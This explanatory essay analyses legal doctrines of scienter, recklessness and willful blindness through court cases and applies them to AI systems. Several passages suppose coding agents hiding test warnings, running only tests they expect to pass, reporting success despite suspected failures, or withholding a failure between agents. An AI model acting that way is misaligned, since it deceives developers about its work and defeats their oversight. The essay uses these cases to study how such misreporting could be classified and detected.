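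Lower courts soon held that recklessness could satisfy the scienter requirement. Cummings (1977) wrote one of the most influential opinions, *Sundstrand Corporation v. Sun Chemical Corporation*, for the federal appeals court in Chicago. In January 1969, during merger talks with Standard Kollsman Industries, Sundstrand took over an option that Standard Kollsman's chairman, John Huarisa, held on a large block of the company's shares. Sundstrand paid for the shares in February, after calling off the merger. Huarisa had projected a profit of at least $2.6 million for 1968, but Standard Kollsman lost $367,803. He had also not disclosed two reports that questioned the company's accounting, which the board had discussed at 25 meetings that year. The court upheld the finding that Huarisa and Standard Kollsman "knew, or were reckless in not knowing" that their earnings figures for the following year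 were grossly inflated.

The court defined recklessness as a highly unreasonable omission that goes beyond even inexcusable negligence. The omission must be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and create a danger of misleading buyers or sellers. The defendant must know of that danger, or it must be "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". The law blog post *Can AI Act With Scienter?* credits this wording to a federal court in Oklahoma, which had used it in 1976.

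The words "must have been aware" have two possible meanings. They may describe an inference, where an obvious danger is strong evidence that the defendant noticed it, but a defendant who convinces the court otherwise will win. They may also state a rule that an obvious danger is enough, so that a defendant who did not notice it still loses. The *Sundstrand* opinion leans towards the inference, since it requires something worse than "white heart/empty head" good faith. But "reckless in not knowing" sounds more like the rule, because it describes people who did not know.

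*Can AI Act With Scienter?* applies the definition to company disclosures drafted by AI. It suggests that the issue may be whether using AI to draft them was itself reckless. That would avoid the need to find a state of mind in the program, because the conduct in question would be people's decision to use it.

Investors who sue for fraud seldom have direct evidence of what an executive thought. Since 1995 a federal statute has required their complaints to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), shareholders alleged that a maker of fibre-optic network equipment had exaggerated the demand for its products. The US Supreme Court held that a judge must assume the alleged facts are true and consider them together. The case may continue only if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter cogent and at least as compelling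 as any opposing inference from those facts.

An even balance is enough for the investors. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought an even balance should not be enough. He wrote that if a jade falcon disappears from a room that only two people could enter, nobody would say there is a strong inference that a particular one of them took it. Researchers who infer from a false output that a model represented the truth also have to compare that inference with rival explanations, and chance or a gap in the model's information is often a serious one.

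The Court also noted in *Tellabs* that every federal appeals court to consider the question had held that recklessness can satisfy the scienter requirement of section 10(b), though those courts disagreed about the degree of recklessness required. The Court did not resolve that disagreement.

### An objective test as a defence

Objective tests usually widen liability, because they cover people who did not notice anything wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), two retail pharmacy companies tried to use an objective test to avoid liability. The public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid often limit what they pay for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. For years, SuperValu and Safeway sold drugs to many customers at a discount while reporting their higher retail prices. According to the private parties who sued on the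 government's behalf, the companies believed that the discounted prices were their usual ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

The claimants relied on the False Claims Act, which imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money. The Act defines the word in three parts, which the Court explained as follows:

1. Actual knowledge refers to what the defendant is aware of.
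2. Deliberate ignorance covers a defendant who is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids finding out.
3. Reckless disregard covers a defendant who is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

The lower courts had ruled for the companies without deciding what the companies believed. "Usual and customary" was ambiguous, and a reasonable person might have read it as the retail price. The lower courts held that this was enough to defeat the claim, even if the companies had thought their reports were false.

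The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this view. Scienter under the Act depends on what the defendant knew and believed, so a defendant is not excused by a mistake that other people might honestly have made but the defendant did not. Justice Thomas compared the companies to a driver who passes a sign that requires only a reasonable speed. The sign is vague, but the driver knows what it means if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable.

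The relevant beliefs are those the defendant held when submitting the claim, so a defence that a lawyer thinks of afterwards does not help. For a similar reason, a model's explanation of an output after someone challenges it is weak evidence of what the model treated as true when it produced that output.

The Court tied the statutory definition to the common law of fraud and cited the commentary on section 526 for the idea that fraud generally involves the lack of an honest belief. In a footnote, however, it acknowledged that some areas of civil law treat people as reckless if they were unaware of a risk so obvious that they should have known of it, and it declined to decide whether the Act does the same.

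### The speaker absorbed in style

People can also neither believe nor doubt a statement because they have never considered whether it is true. In a 1980 article on recklessness, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff imagined checking an advertisement for his firm while so intent on improving its style that he did not notice it might be false or misleading.

In *Recklessness Redefined* (Cambridge Law Journal, 1981), Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of criminal law, argued that whether someone is reckless about the truth of a statement depends on their job. Someone responsible only for style is not at fault for ignoring the substance. Someone responsible for the substance is not reckless either if they believe a colleague has checked it. But a person who knows they are responsible for the statement's truth, and has no idea whether it is true, is reckless even under a subjective test.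 Lawyers have added that a jury would have no difficulty convicting such a person.

Duff (1982) replied in the same journal, in *Professor Williams and Conditional Subjectivism*, that the example was meant only to show that people can genuinely fail to notice an obvious possibility they could easily have noticed. He had not argued that everyone who does so is reckless.

Much depends here on whether recklessness requires awareness or merely the absence of belief, because a person can fail to notice that they have no idea whether something is true. The absorbed editor would not be reckless under a test based on conscious risk or serious doubts. Under *Derry*, however, a speaker who lacks an honest belief commits fraud, and this would include the editor. Section 526 is unclear because limb (b) requires only that speakers lack the confidence they convey, while the commentary describes someone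 conscious of having neither knowledge nor belief.

The editor might claim to have held a background belief that the advertisement was true, as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Duff's reply to Williams gives a reason not to accept this too readily. A person who opens a door carelessly would have acted differently had they believed it was dangerous, but it does not follow that they positively believed it was safe.

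In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Duff argued that failing to notice something can be culpable, because what people notice reflects what they care about. He called his account "practical indifference". His example is a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he was in the pub and it slipped his mind. Forgetting is no excuse, because nobody who cared about the bride would have forgotten. Duff would have a jury consider what, other than indifference, could explain why the defendant missed the risk. A driver distracted by a sudden shock has a good answer. So did a sailor who struck a match while stealing rum and burned down his ship, since the fire endangered his own life too.

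Williams, in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, objected that people can be indifferent only to a risk they know about, and that without this limit recklessness becomes the same as gross negligence. Duff conceded that the distinction between the two is partly one of degree. He thought it still worth drawing, because the reckless person is indifferent to a particular danger or victim, while the negligent person is not paying attention.

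He also rejected the much broader rule the House of Lords adopted in *R v Caldwell* (1981), which treated as reckless almost anyone who created an obvious risk without giving it any thought. Under that rule, an English court had to find a fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence reckless after she lit a fire that destroyed a shed, although she might not have recognised the danger even if she had thought about it. The House of Lords abandoned the rule in 2003.

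A language model that produces fluent text without attention to truth closely resembles the absorbed editor. Researchers have tried to measure this indifference with a "Bullshit Index". Training on approval can polish an answer without giving the model anything like belief or doubt about it. Williams's solution is hard to apply to such a model because it requires a speaker who knows that they are responsible for the truth. Duff's is easier to apply because it depends on why the speaker missed the falsehood. If a model can identify an error when asked about it directly, but repeatedly overlooks it because training rewarded convincing answers, it is more like the bridegroom than the distracted driver. If it cannot identify the error at all, it is closer to the girl with the fire.

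Section 14 of the UK's Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence for a business to make certain false statements recklessly. A statement counted as reckless if it was made regardless of whether it was true or false, even if the maker had no reason to suspect that it might be false. The section therefore covered inattentive speakers without an inquiry into what they were thinking.

Brown (1999) applied the section in *Sunworld Ltd v Hammersmith & Fulham* to a tour operator's brochure for apartments in Greece. The local manager's original form mentioned two unfinished buildings in the gardens. A copywriter left them out, called the lawns and flowers "beautiful" and described the pool area as "very private". The local manager then approved the entry four times, despite written instructions to check every word and not to assume that any of it was correct.

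For Lord Justice Simon Brown, the case depended on whether Sunworld's checking system showed proper regard for the truth of its output, and a single mistake could not settle that question. Judges in an earlier case had held that a business is not reckless merely because its system failed to prevent an error, although they accepted that a system could be so bad that the person who set it up had no regard for the truth. Lord Justice Simon Brown considered it irrelevant that the trial court had found the manager who designed Sunworld's system to be a man of integrity.

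## Court decisions on willful blindness

Fraud claimants rarely need to prove willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact that one strongly suspects, because recklessness is usually enough. The doctrine matters most where a statute requires knowledge. The leading cases therefore concern smuggling, gambling, patents and a ship fire. In each, the judges had to decide when avoiding a fact should count as knowing it.

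### The compartment in the trunk

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a bar in Tijuana, Mexico, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused and later testified that it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted and drove the car across the border alone. It carried 110 pounds of marijuana, worth $6,250, in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

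According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed the people at the border would find nothing either. At trial he admitted seeing a "void" in the trunk, which he had not investigated further, but said he did not know what it was.

Jurors could have concluded that Jewell was lying and had planned the smuggling from the start, or that he never knew for certain what the car contained. The statute punished only people who acted "knowingly", so his lawyer asked the judge to tell jurors to convict only if he knew about the marijuana. The judge refused and told them that they could also convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

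The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning, for the majority, argued that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as certain knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not absolutely sure of. The second argument implies that Jewell knew about the marijuana, while the first applies even if he did not, because it concerns what he deserved.

Browning also worried that drug traffickers would exploit the narrower reading, since it excused deliberate ignorance. He thought that letting juries infer knowledge from the circumstances would not solve the problem, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they were not certain what they were carrying. Jurors could convict such a courier only by disbelieving truthful testimony or ignoring the law.

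### High probability and actual belief

Browning relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows of an existing fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. In their commentary, the drafters called it a "subtle but important question" whether people in Jewell's position act knowingly or only recklessly. They decided that such people act knowingly with respect to existing facts, such as what is in a car, but not with respect to the future results of their conduct. They thought courts already tended to infer knowledge when a defendant had notice that a fact was probably true and could not show an honest belief that it was false.

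The exception for actual belief works much like the rule in *Derry*. Suppose a courier realises that most cars offered on such terms contain drugs but trusts the cousin who supplied this one and believes it contains none. The courier does not have knowledge under the Code, however foolish that belief is.

Section 2.02(7) does not require that a person avoided learning the truth. A traveller who is aware that a locked suitcase very probably contains drugs, but has no means of opening it, has knowledge under the Code without having avoided anything. But Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar, criticised the section for leaving out the buyer who has reason to suspect that goods are stolen, avoids finding out, and forms no belief either way.

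Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the US Supreme Court, dissented in *Jewell* with three colleagues. He accepted the Code's definition but thought the jury instruction fell short of it in three ways. First, it did not tell jurors that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability that the car contained marijuana. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may consciously decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Second, the instruction omitted the exception for actual belief, so jurors might have convicted Jewell because a reasonable man would have searched the car. Third, it allowed a conviction even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the marijuana, and Kennedy thought this meant convicting him without the knowledge that the statute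 required.

The majority conceded that the judge should have stated the first two points directly but considered them implied. It reasoned that Jewell's ignorance could have resulted entirely from a purpose to avoid the truth only if he was aware of facts that made the presence of drugs all but certain. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, covers both points expressly. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was simply negligent, careless or foolish.

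Kennedy also objected that the doctrine favours knowledge gained by sight. In the classic illustration, an innkeeper deliberately stays out of his back room, where he believes guests are gambling. But people also learn facts by hearing and deduction, so the innkeeper may already know about the gambling without having seen it.

### Avoiding and not asking

American judges call a jury instruction on willful blindness an "ostrich instruction". In *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the image of the ostrich to explain whom the doctrine does not cover. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, was part-owner of two houses. A bookmaker named Merino asked to rent the smaller one, supposedly for a friend. Merino's gambling organisation then used it as a "wireroom", where staff took bets by telephone. Janis was guilty of helping the organisation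 only if he knew, when he rented out the house, what it would be used for.

Janis had reason to suspect that bets were being taken at the rented property. He knew Merino and the head of the organisation, Thomas Orlando, and a man he knew to be Orlando's aide often paid the rent. Another gambler, who knew less than Janis, testified that he had thought this possible. The trial judge told jurors that they could infer knowledge from "a combination of suspicion and indifference to the truth".

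The government pointed out that the house stood a short way down a side street off the road Janis took to work, and that he could easily have driven past to see what was happening but never did. Posner replied that Janis had been incurious but had taken no steps to avoid learning the truth. The case would have been different if the house had been on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he might see. Posner wrote that the ostriches of the proverb are not "merely careless birds", because they bury their heads in order not to see. He contrasted Janis with a drug trafficker who stayed away from deliveries, or pretended to be busy under the hood of his car, so that he could deny knowing about them.

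Posner allowed that avoidance can also be purely mental, when someone cuts off their normal curiosity "by an effort of will". A man who buys whisky that he obviously believes is stolen cannot escape liability by refusing to find out for sure. Mental avoidance makes willful blindness harder to identify, because a landlord who forces himself not to think about the house may drive the same route as one who never thinks about it, though only the first is willfully blind. Posner found no evidence of either physical or mental avoidance by Janis.

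The instruction was therefore a mistake, because its discussion of avoidance distracted the jury from deciding whether Janis knew about the wireroom or thought that Orlando's men wanted the house for some private purpose. Posner thought there was plenty of evidence that Janis did know, but the government had not argued that the mistake was harmless, so Janis got a new trial. Posner wrote that such instructions could lead jurors to convict people for negligence when the crime requires intent. The same court found a similar error 25 years later. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Summary jury instructions* (2015), there was no evidence that the defendant, Roberto Macias, had taken steps to avoid confirming his suspicions that he was working for a drug cartel.

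Posner's distinction between failing to investigate and acting to avoid knowledge is useful for classifying an AI agent's conduct, because developers can often see what the agent did before it reported. An agent that never opens a test log has only failed to investigate, as Janis did. An agent that starts printing the log, sees a warning, and rewrites its command to hide warnings has taken a step that keeps it from seeing more of them. The developer would still need evidence that the warning caused the change.

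### The copied deep fryer

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court extended the doctrine of willful blindness to a civil patent case. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool, and patented it in the US in 1991. Six years later, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale outside the United States.

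Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied the design from SEB. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam, which undercut SEB's prices.

SEB sued under a provision that makes a company liable if it "actively induces" others to infringe a patent. Pentalpha argued that it did not know about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued, but a jury found for SEB. The appeals court upheld the verdict because it found that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent, and it considered this a form of actual knowledge.

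Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that the provision requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that disregarding a known risk is not enough. Willful blindness is enough, however, and it has two requirements:

1. The defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant acted deliberately to keep from finding out.

The appeals court's test was too weak in both the knowledge and the conduct it required. Almost any manufacturer of a new product knows of some risk that a patent covers it, and can be indifferent to that risk without trying to stay ignorant. Alito wanted willful blindness to remain clearly worse than recklessness. He wrote that a willfully blind person can "almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

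Alito still upheld the verdict, because a jury could have found both requirements for willful blindness on the evidence. Pentalpha had researched the market, in which sales of SEB's fryer were growing, and thought the technology good enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. Alito gave most weight to Sham's failure to tell the lawyer about SEB's fryer. He could see no motive for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the fryer, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

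Pentalpha commissioned the check but withheld the fact most likely to make it succeed, and it could later produce a lawyer's letter as a sign of good faith. A coding assistant could do something similar by running only the tests it expects to pass, and its records would look better than those of an assistant that ran none.

Kennedy, by now a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He agreed that the provision requires knowledge, but argued that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. A manufacturer may think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not, and so does not know that it infringes. This objection is stronger against Alito's two requirements than against the Model Penal Code, because Alito omitted the Code's exception for actual belief.

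Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary because jurors can already infer knowledge from conduct, including attempts to dispose of evidence. Pentalpha's silence might have persuaded them that it knew about the patent. He suspected that the majority thought it needed willful blindness only because it assumed that knowledge requires certainty, which the law often does not demand. He would have sent the case back for the appeals court to examine the trial record, which included a transcript of over 1,000 pages.

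### Blind-eye knowledge in English law

English judges call willful blindness "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The main modern authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001), usually called the *Star Sea* after the ship involved. In May 1990, two days after the ship left Nicaragua for Belgium, an engineer's cutting torch started a fire in the engine-room workshop. About two and a half hours later, the master turned to the ship's carbon dioxide system, but the crew failed to put the fire out. The owners claimed on their insurance, which valued the ship at $3.2 million.

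Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, insurers need not pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner was "privy" to sending the ship to sea in that state. The insurers argued that the *Star Sea* was unseaworthy because her master did not know how to use the carbon dioxide system properly and the dampers in her funnel were defective. Two other ships in the fleet had already had fires. The insurers argued that the managers' poor response to those fires showed that they had turned a blind eye.

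The House of Lords ruled for the owners. Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge requires "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", with at least a suspicion of a truth that the person does not want to know and refuses to investigate. None of the people whose minds counted as the owner's had suspected that the master was incompetent or the dampers defective. Casemine's summary of the judgment describes the requirement as a firm suspicion of the specific defect and a deliberate decision not to verify it. Under that test, the managers' "completely inadequate" checks did not amount to blind-eye knowledge, and a general sense that the fleet was badly run would not have either.

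English judges state the required suspicion differently from Alito. The case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes Lord Scott's reference to a suspicion that certain facts "may exist", which sounds weaker than a belief that they are highly probable. But as *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) explains, the *Star Sea* test requires a suspicion that is firmly grounded and not speculative, though a lesser one may still help to show dishonesty. By contrast, the "deliberate ignorance" covered by the US False Claims Act requires awareness of only a substantial risk.

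A court may have to combine many small facts to decide whether a suspicion was firm enough. Law Journals' *Group Seven Ltd & anr v Notable Services LLP & anr* (2019) describes a case about a solicitor, Landman, and €100 million that did not belong to the company that claimed to control it. The trial judge had considered the facts separately. On the same facts, the Court of Appeal held that Landman must have had blind-eye knowledge that the money was not the company's.

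Nelson is an odd model for the doctrine. Lord Scott said that Nelson used his blind eye to avoid seeing "what he knew he would see", and if Nelson already knew, no special rule is needed to treat him as knowing. A trial judge reasoned similarly in the case that led to *Deepak Bhatia v Christopher Purkiss* (2023), a High Court appeal by a director whose company had taken part in a tax fraud involving mobile phones. Tax officials had told the director which checks to make on his trading partners. The judge found that he deliberately skipped them, and created files to suggest otherwise, because he was aware of the fraud. She therefore found actual knowledge and did not consider the blind-eye rule. Kennedy recommended this approach in *Global-Tech*.

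### Whether avoiders are as culpable as knowers

Courts cannot infer actual knowledge in every case, because some people who avoid a fact remain unsure of it. Judges who convict them of knowing it usually reason that they are as much to blame as people who know. Posner, quoting an earlier decision of his court, wrote that knowing a fact, and not wanting to know it because one suspects it, may be "if not the same state of mind, the same degree of fault".

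Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, defends a limited version of this argument in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He accepts that willfully ignorant people lack knowledge, so treating them as knowing is a legal fiction. He thinks the fiction is fair when their conduct shows as little regard for other people's interests as that of someone who knew. Anyone who acts despite a serious suspicion is already reckless. If they also failed in a duty to inform themselves, that additional fault may, but need not, make them as culpable as someone who knew. A courier who could have opened a box in ten seconds, but left it shut to have a story for the police, is a much stronger candidate for equal culpability than one who feared being fired for looking. Sarch therefore thinks that the present doctrine covers too many people and needs reform.

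Kennedy's example in *Global-Tech* gives a reason to doubt that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge. One lawyer knowingly helps a client lie in court. Another avoids learning whether a client is lying when the client testifies that he did not fire the shot. The second lawyer is not obviously as bad as the first, and a defence lawyer may have respectable reasons for not pressing a client for the truth. Kennedy cited scholars who think the blame depends on a person's reasons for staying ignorant, and others who consider only whether the conduct was justified.

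Some avoiders are also weak rather than ruthless. Jewell might have left the car in Tijuana if he had opened the compartment and seen the marijuana. Unlike a courier who sees the drugs and drives on, one who never looks has not shown that he is willing to smuggle them. Posner partly answered this objection with the example of a landlord who takes a longer route to work every day to avoid proof that would force him to withdraw. The detour may show how much he wants the gambling to continue. This reply works for people who plan their ignorance in order to carry on, but it is less convincing for someone who cannot face the truth. Sarch's narrower version accounts for that difference better.

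A separate objection is that the doctrine relabels recklessness as knowledge, since looking away does not make a reckless person any more aware of the risk. The reply depends on what a test requires beyond awareness of a risk. Justice Alito's test in Global-Tech requires a belief that the fact is highly probable and a deliberate act to avoid learning of it. The Model Penal Code requires awareness of a high probability and no belief that the fact is false. Both tests cover fewer people than recklessness does, but only the Code's can claim to describe a kind of knowledge, because it concerns what the person thinks is true. Deliberate avoidance is relevant to blame and to what a court may infer, but it does not turn suspicion into knowledge.

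Kennedy thought that only a legislature could decide to treat the two groups alike, even if they were equally blameworthy. He added that moral blame should not matter in patent law, which exists to promote useful inventions and not to punish. Alito replied that he could not see how protecting companies that deliberately stayed ignorant of other people's patents would promote invention. In *Jewell*, Browning had said that the objection about the legislature's role begged the question, since the court was deciding what the statute meant by "knowingly".

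Courts have to decide whether willful blindness counts as knowledge because their verdicts depend on whether the defendant had knowledge. Researchers can instead record the probability a model assigns to a fact separately from whether it avoided checking that fact. Combining the two into a single label of "knowledge" loses information.

### The parts of a test

The tests differ in how much suspicion they require, what counts as avoidance, and whether the reason for it matters.

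| Test | Suspicion | Avoidance | Reason for avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code § 2.02(7) | Awareness of a high probability, with no actual belief to the contrary | Not required | Not required |
| *Giovannetti* | Knowledge or strong suspicion of shady dealings | A physical or mental effort | To avoid acquiring full knowledge |
| *Global-Tech* | Belief in a high probability | Deliberate actions | Not a separate requirement, but useful evidence |
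| *The Star Sea* | A firm suspicion of a specific fact | A decision not to check | A "conscious reason" for not looking |

Willful blindness requires that the person actually suspected the truth. For a model, the equivalent would be some sign that it treated a test failure as likely before it reported success. A warning somewhere in its input would not be enough on its own.

None of these tests separately requires that the person could have checked the fact, but a person can choose not to check only if checking was possible. Jewell, for example, could have looked into the void in the trunk. It also matters how hard the check was, because people skip difficult checks for ordinary reasons. When a check is easy and the suspicion is strong, a preference for not knowing becomes a more likely explanation for skipping it.

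The person must also have chosen not to use that means, which excludes people who never thought of it. An editor too absorbed to notice that an advertisement might be false has not decided against checking it. Judges infer a choice most readily when the person departed from what they would normally have done, as in Posner's imagined detour or Sham's silence towards his own lawyer.

Lawyers disagree most about whether the person must also have wanted to be able to deny knowledge later. Glanville Williams, whose account both sides in *Jewell* cited, thought so. In his account, the willfully blind person suspects the fact, realises that it is probable, and declines to get final confirmation in order to be able to deny knowledge. Williams wrote that "this, and this alone, is wilful blindness". In a later drug case, *United States v. Jesus Dario*, Kennedy objected to a *Jewell* instruction because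 the prosecution had not shown that the defendant avoided the truth "in order to concoct a defense". Neither the Ninth Circuit's current instruction nor Alito's test requires this motive.

Requiring this motive would protect people who look away out of fear or to save trouble, but it would make the doctrine much harder to prove. It would also exclude many trained models. A model may skip checks because training rewarded quick, confident reports, without representing anything about a later accusation. Alito's test does not require this motive, but someone would still have to show that the model treated the fact as highly probable and skipped the check to avoid finding out.

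## Cases where the speaker is a company or a computer program

A company has no mind, and the employee who writes its statement may not be the one who knows it is false. The judges in the *Star Sea* had to decide whose minds counted as the shipowner's before they could decide what the shipowner suspected. Courts have faced a similar problem with computer programs, which can make trades or generate statements while nobody is watching.

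### One employee's knowledge

A rule of attribution treats one person's knowledge or conduct as another's. The basic one for companies is *respondeat superior*, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a sales manager lies to a customer to win a contract for the company, the company has committed fraud, and a court can reach that conclusion without a theory of the corporate mind.

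Dishonesty is harder to establish when the person who makes a false statement believes it and someone else knows it is false. In *Armstrong v Strain*, an English case of the early 1950s, the owner of a bungalow knew about its structural problems, but his agent did not and recommended it to the buyers. The trial judge, Mr Justice Devlin, held that combining two innocent states of mind does not produce a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The owner would have been liable if he had deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would mislead buyers, because he would then have been dishonest himself.

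### The sum of what a bank's employees knew

The leading American case for adding together what a company's employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, presented several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report these withdrawals, and prosecutors charged that the failure was willful.

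The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction. It reasoned that companies divide duties and information among their staff, so a bank could otherwise avoid knowing its obligations by spreading that knowledge across employees.

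The instruction covered only knowledge. To conclude that the bank had acted willfully, jurors had to find either that an employee had done so or that the failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules. The case therefore gives weaker support than its reputation suggests for finding a company guilty by combining what innocent employees knew separately. The teller who handed over the cash could see the whole withdrawal, and in the judge's example each employee knew a different part of the reporting rule. The bank also had a legal duty to report, which it could meet only by bringing that information together.

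A company that makes a false statement has not necessarily failed in any such duty. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a collective knowledge instruction under the False Claims Act. Under that instruction, a jury could have found that a contractor knew its claims were false even if no employee knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judges thought this amounted to a loose form of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who could and should have found out, whereas the Act requires at least reckless disregard.

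### The dispute over corporate scienter

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud under section 10(b) must prove the company's scienter, and the US Supreme Court has never explained how. In *Structural Scienter* (2024), Erickson sorts the federal appeals courts' answers.

On the strictest view, investors must identify one employee who both made the false statement and had the guilty state of mind. No appeals court applies quite so strict a rule. In a 2004 case, the Fifth Circuit also considered officials who had ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information or wording for it. The Fourth and Seventh Circuits let investors start a case before they can name the guilty employee. The Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Someone who knew the real figure would surely have approved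 so dramatic a statement, so a judge could infer that someone had lied without knowing who.

The Sixth Circuit went further in a 2014 case against Omnicare, the pharmacy company whose opinions about legal compliance later came before the Supreme Court. The appeals court held that senior managers' knowledge can count even if they had no part in making the statement, as long as they tolerated or recklessly disregarded it after it came out. The court wanted to exclude junior employees, "perhaps in another country", who happen to know something that contradicts a public announcement. It did not settle how senior a manager has to be.

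The broadest approach, collective scienter, lets a court combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement, or add together pieces of knowledge held by several people. The Second and Ninth Circuits have said they might accept this in some cases. According to Erickson, neither had yet relied on it to let a case proceed, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit questioned whether the theory was viable.

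Erickson thinks the courts are right to hesitate. Nobody at a large company can check whether information held by employees in different departments would, if put together, contradict a sentence in a press release. Making the company pay for a statement it could not have prevented does little to deter fraud and may lead it to disclose less. But insisting on one guilty person rewards ignorance, because a company could make all its announcements through spokespeople with no access to inside information and keep that information as dispersed as possible.

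Erickson proposes examining the decisions that determined who in the company would learn what. Senior managers choose a company's reporting channels, its oversight and its response to warnings. If these are badly deficient, a court could infer scienter from them even when no individual knew that the statement was false. If they are sound and one employee got around them, that would count against attributing the employee's guilt to the company. She borrows the idea from federal sentencing guidelines, under which an effective compliance programme can reduce a convicted company's fine by up to 95 percent.

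The Sixth Circuit had already declined to look for scienter in "the corporation itself", an idea it considered highly theoretical. Erickson replies that a company's structure is the product of intentional choices by real people. That is true, but managers can choose a cheap reporting system without meaning to hide anything, and a court that inferred fraud from the poor system alone would come close to punishing negligence. The inference is much stronger if someone had warned the managers that bad news was not reaching the people who wrote the announcements. The court reasoned similarly in *Sunworld*, where a single error in a holiday brochure did not show that the company ran its checking system without regard for the truth.

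AI systems can divide information in the same way. Suppose that one coding agent reads a test log and another writes the report, and that the first never passes on the failure it found. The second agent's report is false but contradicts nothing in its own input. A developer who examined the agents one at a time would find no lie. The fault, if there is one, lies in how somebody arranged the flow of information between them. (Perrier's formal measure of company knowledge, discussed with the experiments, bears on the same problem.)

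### Trades made by deterministic software

In February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made a contract with each other. The case, *B2C2 v Quoine*, arose from trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 used software that set prices automatically. In April 2017, a fault left Quoine's own trading program unable to obtain outside prices, and almost no orders remained in the platform's market for exchanging ether and bitcoin. B2C2's software then fell back on a price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, which Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders, had written into it. Quoine's platform automatically bought ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the going rate, for customers who had borrowed to trade.

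Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price. A court may refuse to enforce a contract for that reason, but usually only if the other party knew of the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, noted that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. He compared them to a kitchen blender, which does what its owner sets it to do without any knowledge of what it is doing. He therefore considered what Boonen knew and intended when writing the software.

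Most of the appeal judges agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing that only a mistaken customer would accept the price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They considered his knowledge up to the time the contract was made, so a programmer who learned of a fault before then and left the software running could not rely on having been unaware of it when he wrote the program. The judges found that Boonen had no such knowledge, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

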